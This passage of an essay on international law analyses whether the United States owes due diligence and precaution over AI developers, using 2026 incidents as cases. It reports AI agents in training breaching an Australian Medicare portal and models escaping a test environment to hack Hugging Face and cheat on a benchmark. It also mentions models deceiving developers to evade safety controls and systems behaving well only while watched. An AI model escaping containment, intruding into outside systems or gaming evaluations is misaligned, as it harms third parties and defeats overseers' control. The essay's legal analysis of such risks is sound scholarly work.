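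The activity could still count as dangerous despite the minor outcome, because the 2001 articles also cover a low probability of disastrous harm. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was asked at a parliamentary hearing whether one of the company's models could breach Australian water, gas or oil facilities. Kwon answered "We don't know", because it would depend on each facility's security. Australia could therefore argue that the United States had failed to supervise a dangerous activity.

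Coco and Dias would not accept that as a breach of the no-harm rule, because in their view a state breaches the rule only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. This is hard to reconcile with treating the rule as an obligation of conduct, under which a careful state owes no compensation. It also seems inconsistent with the ICJ's decision against Costa Rica for failing to assess the risks of its road, even though the road had not been shown to cause significant harm. Australia would do better to rely on that decision, although the duty to assess risks has so far applied to physical projects.

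Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would rule out training an agent on live websites, but less drastic options existed. After the breach, OpenAI added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online in an unintended way. It did so quickly, which suggests that similar monitoring was feasible in June. But a safeguard that a company adopts after an accident is not proof that its government should have required it beforehand.

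The last element is what the United States did. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* explains that President Trump's administration largely dismantled the previous administration's AI safeguards, calling them barriers to innovation. International law does not oblige the United States to keep any particular AI rule, and laws passed by individual states, such as California, also count as American measures. But if Washington lacked the power to inspect OpenAI's training runs, it could not use that as a defence. The *Alabama* arbitrators rejected the same excuse from Britain in 1872.

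The United States probably did not breach a duty of due diligence on 19 June. Its light regulation is open to criticism, but Australia would struggle to prove that US officials should have foreseen this kind of intrusion, and would find it even harder to prove significant harm.

### What the United States should have known after Hugging Face

A month later, a state hosting AI developers would have found it much harder to plead ignorance. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating two models, one of them unreleased, when they escaped from a closed test environment to cheat on a benchmark. They then entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Delangue later called the episode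 "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

Officials could learn this from company disclosures and press reports. OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion and said that it expected such attacks "to become more commonplace" as models grew better at hacking (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, 22 July). A day later the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests. By 10 August, former officials and security experts were warning that American government systems could be next (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*).

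The Hugging Face intrusion turned a theoretical risk into a documented one. But Hugging Face is an American company, so the intrusion was not obviously a cross-border matter in itself. It also cannot be used to prove what officials knew in June, because it became public only after the Medicare breach.

This also weakens a difficulty that Dias concedes, which is that state responsibility usually arises from foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would choose a Medicare portal, but after July a government could see that more intrusions were likely without knowing an agent's next target.

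Signs of the danger may have existed even earlier. In its technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI dated the behaviour behind it to May, before the Medicare breach, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*. If a government must actively seek information about risks, as the ICJ held for climate change, Australia could argue that American officials should have been checking AI companies for risks in the spring. The argument is not very strong. OpenAI worked out the date afterwards, which does not show that anyone recognised the danger in May, and the ICJ was dealing with a risk that scientists had documented for decades.

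The better criticism is that the government did not demand the results of OpenAI's investigation during the seven weeks between the White House's monitoring and the email to Australia. Once officials knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into one outside organisation, they had an obvious reason to ask whether the agents had broken into others. OpenAI had part of the answer by 12 August. With those results, the government could have warned Australia about four weeks sooner, while the portal was still vulnerable. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania was at fault for failing to give a warning.

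It is not publicly known whether American officials asked. The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face incident (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), but an agency can investigate without commenting. There is also no public evidence that American officials knew about Australia before the Australians did. The comparison with Albania therefore depends on what American officials should have found out, and the harm was still minor.

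### A second breach after the September notice

Two of the five answers would stay the same if, in December 2026, another OpenAI agent in training entered a different Australian government portal and copied more aggregate statistics.

| Element | June breach | Similar breach in December |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Doubtful | Yes, of the type of danger and the company involved |
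| Seriousness | Probably not "significant" | Probably not, unless repeated incidents count together |
| Available measures | Feasible, but not yet an obvious requirement | Familiar, and already in use at OpenAI |
| Conduct | Hard to call careless | Depends on what officials did after September |

After a second breach, the United States could no longer say that it had not foreseen the danger, because Albanese had announced the first one in New York during the UN General Assembly and OpenAI had apologised for it. Australia would still be wise to have sent Washington a formal notice, since a notice from one government to another is the clearest way to prove what a host state knew. OpenAI's email went to the victim state and Albanese complained to Altman, so neither was such a notice. The answer would probably be much the same if a different American developer caused the second breach, given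 what Anthropic and Meta had disclosed in the summer.

The case would now depend mostly on what the government had done since September. If officials had done nothing, they would be in a similar position to the government that ignored the warning about the hospital. If they had ordered OpenAI to isolate its training systems and checked that it did, they would have a good defence even though an agent got out again. The most likely case may be in between, where the government relied on OpenAI's promise to improve. That could be reasonable for a few weeks, but after a repeat of the same failure it would look much less like the "vigilance" over private operators that the ICJ required in *Pulp Mills*.

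Under the no-harm rule, Australia's main obstacle would still be showing that the harm was serious enough. It could borrow Kreuzer's argument that small losses add up, especially since OpenAI's models had already breached several Australian government websites. Otherwise it would need to rely on the *Corfu Channel* duty, which has no stated threshold of harm but requires Australia to show that its sovereignty was infringed. If the second agent shut down a hospital's computers instead of copying statistics, Australia would have a strong argument on every element except conduct, which would still depend on how the United States responded. Australia would also have to address causation, since the hospital's own poor security might have contributed to the harm.

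### Replies from a host state

The United States could reasonably answer that states have no settled practice of holding each other responsible for private AI agents. Australia's response supports that answer. Albanese complained to the company, set up an inquiry that would consider criminal charges against it, and spoke of new Australian laws. In each case, Australia treated the breach as a matter between a government and a company. These steps don't help create a custom of holding states responsible, though they don't show that Australia thinks it has no claim against the United States. The United States also rejects a general duty of due diligence for cyber operations.

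Coco and Dias can reply that a general rule does not need separate state practice for each technology. The ICJ applied the duty of prevention to a pulp mill without first looking for a custom about pulp mills. This is a good answer if an AI agent causes a flood or a fire, but it is less convincing for the Medicare breach, because the dispute is about whether the general rule covers that type of harm.

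Coco and Dias argue that the no-harm rule reaches beyond the environment. They cite the ILC's rapporteur on the subject, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to limit the topic to ecology or to any other single type of physical activity. They also argue that the rule originated partly in disputes over hostile propaganda and the treatment of foreigners. The rapporteur was still writing about physical uses of territory, so his remark does not extend the rule to non-physical harm. To support that extension, Coco and Dias rely on examples of practice: revenue lost when boundaries were drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people.

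These examples are very different from a copied spreadsheet, because anxiety about a nuclear accident and the cost of moving people usually result from a physical danger. Coco and Dias also cite treaty duties to prevent electrical equipment from disrupting other countries' telecommunications and to stop certain false broadcasts. Those duties are closer to the spreadsheet case, but a critic could say that states wrote special treaties because the general rule did not cover such harm. The ILC also limited its 2001 articles to physical consequences. Custom may not have the same limit, but Australia would be asking a court to go beyond the best-known text on the subject.

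A host state can also object that strict supervision would slow innovation and drive developers to countries that supervise less. Due diligence partly accommodates this objection because it requires only reasonable measures. Coco and Dias want states to choose carefully which AI applications carry acceptable risks, not to halt progress in AI. The objection is serious against a rule that the government must approve every training run, but weak against a duty to report break-ins, which Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support. A large company's support is not conclusive, since it can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can, but reporting that an agent has entered a foreign government's server requires little paperwork.

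The host state gains most from the innovation, while some of the risk falls on people who have no vote there. The no-harm rule exists for that situation. Canada also had an interest in the Trail smelter's output, but it still had to pay for the damage the smelter caused across the border.

### Measures a diligent host state could take

The measures below differ in legal support. The first four extend duties that courts or the ILC have already recognised in other contexts. The rest are either proposals, mostly from Coco and Dias or Dias's later article, or responses to the 2026 incidents.

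| Measure | Existing authority | Standing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and officials able to supervise AI developers | *Alabama*, *Pulp Mills* | Legal support |
| Investigating and stopping a harmful operation after specific notice | *Corfu Channel* | Legal support, though states dispute it for cyber operations |
| Warning another state of a known danger | *Corfu Channel*, 2001 articles | Legal support if the danger is serious |
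| Actively seeking information about risks | Climate opinion | Legal support in environmental law, arguable for AI |
| Risk assessment before dangerous training or release | *Pulp Mills*, for industrial projects | Proposal by analogy |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers | No direct authority | Proposal |
| Isolated test systems and monitoring that can halt a run | No direct authority | Proposal, but industry practice may make it part of reasonable care |
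| Independent audits and human oversight | No direct authority | Proposal |
| Compensation for foreign victims | ILC principles of 2006, not binding | Proposal |

Risk assessment has the best chance of moving into the supported group. For that to happen, a court would need to accept that training an agent with internet access can resemble an industrial activity that may cause significant harm abroad. Coco and Dias propose that the assessment continue throughout a system's life and cover both its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and misuse by others. For an agent in training, that means starting well before public release. An assessment at release would have missed the Medicare agent, which was never a public product.

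Human oversight is hard to provide in practice. Coco and Dias warn that people tend to trust a machine's decisions and may fail to notice its errors. Scale was also a problem at OpenAI, which had to search through billions of runs to find the breach. A rule that a human must supervise each agent would achieve little if almost two months passed before anyone looked at what the agent had done. Automatic alerts, with trained staff who have the authority to stop a run, would be more useful.

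Compulsory reporting would probably bring the quickest improvement. Australia already requires companies to disclose intrusions into their own systems within 72 hours and, according to The Straits Times, may introduce a similar duty for AI companies whose products cause breaches. If the United States had required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the US government would have known by about 15 August. It could then have told Australia through the UN's directory of government cyber contacts, 26 days before OpenAI's email arrived in a public inbox.

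## Precaution and the risk of catastrophe from AI

By the autumn of 2026, governments could foresee more break-ins by AI agents because several had already happened. Some researchers fear a disaster that nobody could learn from in this way. People would build an AI system more capable than themselves, give it a goal that did not quite match what they wanted, and find that they could neither correct it nor switch it off. In the worst version, the system would pursue its goal in a way that killed everyone. Scientists disagree about whether this could happen, so a state accused of ignoring the danger could argue that it was unproven.

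Lawyers developed the precautionary principle to deal with harms that are possible but unproven. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the principle already obliges states to regulate AI.

Precaution differs from prevention, the duty behind most of the pollution cases. According to de Sadeleer's *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, prevention deals with risks that people can assess and calculate, such as the chance that an old dam will burst, while precaution deals with risks they only suspect.

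### Principle 15 and its two forms

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the declaration that governments adopted at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". They should apply this approach "according to their capabilities". The declaration is not binding, but many treaties use wording taken from it.

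This is the *weak form* of precaution. It removes one excuse for delay, but a government can still argue that the threat is not serious or that the proposed measure costs too much. Small island states pressed for it in the climate talks of the early 1990s, when there was less evidence that people were warming the planet. Vanuatu's ambassador told the negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

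In the *strong form*, whoever proposes a risky activity must first prove that it is safe. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close, stating that activities "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand their possible harm. Drug regulation is similar. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) points out that American regulators approve a new medicine only after extensive testing, and that the developer must show it meets the safety standard. Druzin and colleagues want to put the same burden on AI developers, because they know most about their own products. The planetary protection rules require engineers to count spores, but there is no accepted method for proving that a very capable AI system will stay under control. A strict version of the rule might therefore stop AI development altogether.

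Treaties also differ on what triggers precaution, which De Sadeleer found in about 60 multilateral treaties. The 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic requires only "reasonable grounds for concern" and does not limit precaution to serious or irreversible damage. American officials have preferred the term "precautionary approach", which sounds less binding than the "precautionary principle" used by EU institutions. The choice of word shows that some states were wary of accepting a duty, although De Sadeleer dismisses the disagreement as a semantic squabble.

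### What courts have said about its legal status

International trade judges have twice avoided deciding whether precaution is part of general international law. In a 1998 dispute over Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that precaution, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". It added that precaution could not by itself override the ordinary reading of a trade treaty. In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified crops found that lawyers were still debating the question and that no international court had settled it.

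Precaution was more successful in trade law as a defence. In a 2001 case about a ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from a respected source. A state that restricted imports of an AI product could use that reasoning. But the ruling only permits governments to act, and the argument Druzin and his colleagues make requires a duty to act.

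In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina argued for something like the strong form, under which Uruguay would have had to prove its mill was harmless. The International Court of Justice (2010) accepted that precaution might help in interpreting the river treaty but refused to reverse the burden of proof. The burden therefore stayed with Argentina, which lost its pollution claim for lack of evidence.

The next year, in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) issued the most useful decision for anyone who wants precaution to bind states. It advised on the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. International mining regulations already required these states to apply precaution, but the chamber went further and called precaution an integral part of due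 diligence. A state therefore breaches its duty of diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber also saw a "trend" towards precaution becoming customary law. The duty may be stricter for states with more scientific knowledge and technical skill, which for AI would chiefly mean the United States and China.

In its climate opinion thirteen years later, ITLOS (2024) quoted the remark about a trend without saying whether the trend was complete. It did not need to decide this, because the law of the sea convention defines pollution to include substances that are *likely* to do harm, and the tribunal found precaution implicit in that definition. States must therefore apply precaution when regulating greenhouse gases that affect the sea, even if there is insufficient evidence of how probable or severe the harm is.

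The International Court of Justice was more guarded in its 2025 climate opinion. It listed precaution among several "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying other rules, and called it the "precautionary approach or principle", which avoided choosing between the two disputed names. It also agreed with the seabed chamber that precaution is part of due diligence, and held that it guides states in deciding how much care they owe. The Court therefore gave precaution two of the three possible roles for a principle, as an aid to interpretation and as part of a standard of conduct, but did not recognise a free-standing duty of precaution.

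### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Druzin has also signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their article runs to several stages, but the core of it is short:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It covers uncertain threats to human survival, not just threats to the environment.
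3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including those that private companies create.
4. Advanced AI may be such a threat, although scientists disagree about how likely it is.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

**Precaution as a general principle.** Druzin and colleagues' claim that precaution is a general principle goes further than any of the court decisions above. They rely mostly on treaties, textbooks and EU case law. The treaties are evidence that states recognise precaution, and a lawyer could use them under the ILC's approach to principles formed within the international legal system. But states disagree about what triggers precaution and whether it is a principle at all, so they have not clearly recognised it as "intrinsic" to that system. Druzin and colleagues' argument depends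 little on this premise, because if precaution is already part of due diligence, it can influence what a state must do without being a general principle in its own right.

**Human survival.** The weakest premise is that precaution reaches beyond the environment, and much more depends on it. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is about environmental degradation. The ITLOS opinions concerned the sea, and the ICJ opinion concerned the climate. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution in general international law covers only the environment.

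The authors reply that precaution already covers public health. The WTO's agreement on food safety permits, but does not require, governments to take provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. An EU court has applied precaution to health and consumer safety as well as the environment, though EU law binds only the EU's members. The authors also argue that environmental law was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". That is true, but most law is meant to protect people, so the same argument would extend precaution to most law.

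A better argument starts from the reasons for the rule. Precaution exists because some damage cannot be undone and because proof may come too late to prevent it. Both reasons apply to human extinction at least as strongly as to a polluted river. This is a good case for states to extend precaution to AI, but it does not show that they have done so. The extension would be easiest for an epidemic caused by a pathogen designed with the help of AI, because governments already accept precaution in public health.

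The rule also fits environmental science better than it fits AI. De Sadeleer describes several kinds of uncertainty, such as missing data, too many variables, or too little research to explain cause and effect. In these cases scientists usually have a chemical or an activity to study. The AI system that worries researchers most may not exist yet, so they are unsure what it will be like as well as what it will do. De Sadeleer asks whether uncertainty can be separated from ignorance, and international law has no settled answer. A host state could argue, as Uruguay did before the International Court of Justice, that governments need not assess "remote or purely speculative risks".

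**The right to life.** The general premise is sound. The right appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds the United States but not China, which has signed but not ratified it. According to the paper, the right is also customary law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, says in General Comment 36 that states must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The threat need not come from a state or even a person, since the committee's examples include disease and industrial accidents.

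Lawyers dispute how far a state owes human rights duties to people abroad, which complicates most cross-border claims. A claim about extinction risk also avoids this dispute, because an AI system that killed everyone would kill the host state's own population too. If the host state were the United States, its duty to protect Americans would be enough to begin the legal argument.

It is hard to say how much evidence the right to life requires before a state must act. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. No one could meet that test for a future AI system. The paper relies instead on cases about dangerous activities, where the court has required states to license and supervise hazards such as rubbish dumps and reservoirs. It reads these cases generously.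 In the best known, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the risk was neither new nor uncertain, since officials had received an expert report on the danger two years before a methane explosion at an Istanbul dump killed 39 people in 1993.

They also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to islanders' lives from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. But the committee thought this left Australia time to act and found no breach of the right to life. It did find breaches of other rights. General Comment 36 expressly endorses precaution only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

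*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) helps them more. After a gold mine spilled cyanide, a family complained to the European court, which could not establish that the pollution had worsened their son's asthma. It still found that Romania had failed to assess the risks properly and to inform the public, and it cited precaution in its reasoning. The case concerned the right to private and family life, not the right to life, and it was again about the environment. But it shows that a court can examine whether the government looked into a danger even when cause and effect cannot be proved.

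A narrower argument than the paper's therefore seems stronger. The right to life already requires due diligence, and courts treat precaution as part of due diligence, at least for the environment. Applying the same standard to a threat from AI would be a modest step. If a court took it, a state could not dismiss credible warnings merely because experts disagreed. It would have to assess the risk and have some legal framework for dealing with it. That is less than a duty to prevent extinction, and the paper leaves open what form regulation should take. A government with a light AI law could argue that it had done enough.

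### How experts rate the risk

The narrower argument still depends on a credible threat. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and AI, in which over a third thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, but that figure appears to come from another survey they also cite. The difference matters because someone can think a disaster is possible without giving it a 10% chance.

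Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a larger and more informative survey. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. People with a record of accurate forecasting have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate was 0.38% by 2100, while specialists in AI risk put the chance at about 3%.

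These numbers are personal judgments, because there are no past cases from which to calculate how often advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Designing AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting their effects on society, and most of the researchers whom Grace's team invited did not reply. The surveys do show that concern is common in the field and that informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than ten.

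Governments have also commissioned a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, from a panel led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, in January 2025, found broad agreement that existing systems could not escape human control in a catastrophic way, but experts differed greatly on whether later systems might do so within several years. The February 2026 edition reached a similar view of existing systems but noted that they were improving at relevant tasks, such as working without supervision. The panel did not settle on a probability for such a loss of control.

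Both editions came out before the incidents of summer 2026, which add a different kind of evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. OpenAI's models did something of this general type when they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark. People regained control, and the incident fell far short of extinction, but it showed that the mechanism exists in practice.

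Some in the technology industry have called the danger imaginary. In 2024 the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risk, saying it would force developers into "speculative fiction", and the governor vetoed the bill. However, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have expressed concern about the risk. They may have commercial reasons for making their products sound powerful, but their companies are the best placed to cause a disaster, and a government would look careless if it ignored their warning.

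The evidence meets the seabed chamber's test of "plausible indications of potential risks", because researchers can describe how the harm might happen, many of them take it seriously, and early versions of the behaviour have occurred outside the laboratory. It does not meet the higher standard in the climate opinion, where the International Court of Justice said that due diligence becomes more demanding if "generally recognized scientific evidence" makes significant harm highly probable. The risk is therefore credible enough that a careful state should investigate it and take affordable measures. On present evidence, it would be much harder to show that the law requires a state to halt AI development.

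### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows why the choice between cost-benefit analysis and precaution matters. Suppose a company wants to train a powerful new AI system, and a disaster would cost the world €100 trillion. The government can require either isolated testing with outside monitoring, which costs €2 billion, or a year's delay, which costs €50 billion. Suppose also, for simplicity, that either measure would remove the risk completely.

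The Hand formula compares the cost of each measure with the expected loss.

| Invented chance of disaster | Expected loss | Monitoring (€2 billion) | Year's delay (€50 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | €1 billion | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1 in 1,000 | €100 billion | Worthwhile | Worthwhile only if monitoring is unavailable |
| 1 in 100 | €1 trillion | Worthwhile | Worthwhile only if monitoring is unavailable |

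Monitoring is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 50,000. Sceptics put the chance below that and worried experts put it above, so a government's decision will depend on which group it trusts, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

A government can apply Principle 15 without choosing a row of the table. It asks whether the damage would be serious or irreversible, whether there is credible evidence of a threat, and which measure deals with the threat at the lowest cost. If the evidence is credible, it should require monitoring, even though that would be a waste of money on the sceptics' figure. It should not impose the delay, because monitoring gives the same protection for €48 billion less. Under the strong form, the company would have to prove the system safe before training it, whatever the cost of waiting.

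The example also shows when precaution is a mistake. Spending €2 billion to avoid an expected loss of €1 billion would be hard to defend if good data supported the figure of 1 in 100,000, as they might for a dam. Precaution makes sense when a government has no sound basis for choosing between the rows. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that monitoring works. If a dangerous system could behave well while being watched, monitoring would no longer be a cheap substitute for delay, and the government would have to compare two measures whose benefits were as uncertain as the risk.

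### Whether precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential criticism of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that almost every choice, including the choice to wait, carries some risk of serious harm, so a strong precautionary principle threatens to be "paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A ban on AI, for example, might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a treatment that would have saved millions of people, and the deaths of patients in the meantime would also be irreversible.

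This objection is very strong against a duty to prove safety but weaker against Principle 15, which requires only cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues also point out that Sunstein did not reject precaution altogether. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Under it, regulators should allow a large margin of safety while choosing the least costly means. Critics who cite Sunstein against all regulation of extreme AI risks therefore leave out part of his view. But he was recommending a policy, so his view is not evidence that international law already requires precaution.

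Extreme risks create another difficulty, because a large enough loss has a high expected cost even when its probability is tiny. Suppose someone makes the invented loss a million times larger by counting all the future generations that extinction would prevent. A one-in-a-billion chance of disaster would then have an expected cost of €100 billion, enough to justify the year's delay. But the same reasoning would justify the government in hurrying if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that only advanced AI could save humanity from some future plague. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

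The difficulty is more serious for cost-benefit analysis than for precaution, provided that precaution requires some evidence of the risk. A government that acts only on plausible indications of a risk can ignore catastrophic scenarios that no evidence supports. But someone must decide which indications are plausible. Courts have done so with the help of toxicologists and climate scientists, who had decades of shared data. Judges would have much less to rely on in a case about AI.

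Other critics accept the need for rules but object to what a precautionary approach would regulate. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that risk frameworks built on precaution suit older AI systems better than language models. It would instead regulate particular applications case by case. That seems sensible for a medical chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, but it would not deal with a system that caused harm before anyone had put it to use. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was still in training.

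Rivalry between states is a harder problem than any of these. Druzin and colleagues compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If the United States stopped training powerful systems and other countries did not, a less careful developer might take the lead, and the total risk could rise. A government could then claim that continuing was the precautionary choice, and this might be true even though the claim would also serve its own interests.

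Governments have reason to apply precaution jointly. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused, but it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks because "prudence and caution" required it. Governments that host AI developers could likewise share information about the risks when a system escapes from its test environment, and neither side would have to stop its research first.

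## How duties on states reach AI companies

States owe the duties of due diligence and precaution, but companies such as OpenAI train the models and run the agents. To meet these duties, a government must therefore get the companies to act, usually by legislating. National courts can also use international norms to interpret laws that already bind companies, and people harmed can sue under liability rules that do not depend on international law.

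### Why the principles rarely bind a company directly

States make treaties and customary law mainly to govern their own conduct. The duty of due diligence concerns what a state tolerates under its jurisdiction or control, and a company has no jurisdiction over anyone. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration limits the reasons governments can give for delay, and the Martens Clause applies only in war. Even Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty leaves it to each state to control its space companies.

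A few courts have considered whether customary international law could bind a company itself. Three Eritreans sued the Canadian mining company Nevsun in British Columbia, alleging forced labour at a mine in Eritrea. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada voted five to four to let the claims based on customary law proceed, because it was not "plain and obvious" that they would fail. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether the company had broken customary law.

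The case would be of limited help against an AI developer. A company, like anyone else, can enslave or torture people, but only a state can commit the wrong of failing to supervise dangerous activities under its jurisdiction.

### State laws in America

Three American states have passed laws regulating the companies that train the most powerful AI models, often called *frontier* models. The dates and duties below for New York and Illinois come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

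| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

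International law does not directly require incident reports or independent audits, so these legislatures have gone further than any court has said a host state must. But the fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation.

The laws also leave gaps that affect foreign victims. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53, although the law was in force and the company is based in San Francisco. Even if OpenAI had been required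 to report it, the report would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to Australia.

None of the three laws appears to have been a response to an international obligation. SB 53 followed the governor's 2024 veto of a stricter bill and a report he then commissioned from experts. The legislature found that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. That is close to what the *Alabama* arbitrators required of Britain, but the lawmakers did not present it as a rule of international law.

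Europe followed a similar path. Thomas Burri (2022), a Swiss professor of international law, found in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that international law had played little part in the EU's AI law and that non-binding ethical guidelines had shaped it much more. The EU now plans to use that law to carry out the Council of Europe convention, so here the legislation came before the treaty duty.

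A state can meet an obligation of conduct with a law passed for other reasons. The United States could therefore cite California's SB 53 as evidence of diligence even if no California legislator knew of the no-harm rule. But lawmakers who do not see a law as carrying out an international duty may repeal it without considering that duty. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If it succeeded against SB 53, the federal government would have removed some of the best evidence that the United States supervises its AI developers.

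The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord under which companies should commission outside safety checks and track risks during training. The accord has no compulsory timetable and no penalties, but a court might use it as evidence against a company that signed it and then skipped the checks.

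### Human rights due diligence

The best-known international standard for companies is also soft law. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. Under the 31 principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The companies' responsibility applies everywhere, even where national law requires less. Google, Microsoft and Meta have publicly committed to the principles.

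A company meets this responsibility mainly through *human rights due diligence*, the process by which it finds, prevents and accounts for its effects on human rights. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent with access to the internet. It should:

- assess whose rights the agent could affect, including people who never use its products;
- act on the findings, for example by blocking the agent from hospital systems;
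- check whether the measures work;
- report publicly on what it has done.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every risk at once should start with the most severe risks and those where delay would make the harm irreversible. This is close to precaution, although the Guiding Principles don't use the word.

The term "due diligence" causes confusion because business people use it to mean a process for managing risk, while human rights lawyers use it to mean a standard of conduct. Jonathan Bonnitcha and Robert McCorquodale (2017) argued in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* that the principles combine the two meanings. A company could complete every step of the process and still behave carelessly.

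Human rights due diligence also covers less than the no-harm rule in one respect, because it addresses only harm to people's rights. The Medicare agent copied aggregate statistics, which harmed no identifiable person's rights, so the Guiding Principles apply little to the breach. They would be much more relevant if an agent shut down a hospital and patients missed treatment.

Some governments want a binding treaty on business and human rights, and in 2014 the Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start work on one. The United States and the EU's members on the Council voted against it. Negotiators have met more than ten times since then but have not finished. The drafts would require states to make companies carry out human rights due diligence, so a company would still owe its duties under national law.

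Without waiting for the treaty, France passed a law in 2017 that requires its largest companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" covering serious risks to human rights and the environment. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). The ruling suggests that a company's vigilance may have to extend to what customers do with its products. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be misuse of its models. But the French law covers only companies headquartered in France, which excludes the main American developers. The EU adopted a broader directive in 2024, then narrowed it and postponed it to 2029.

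### Urgenda and Shell

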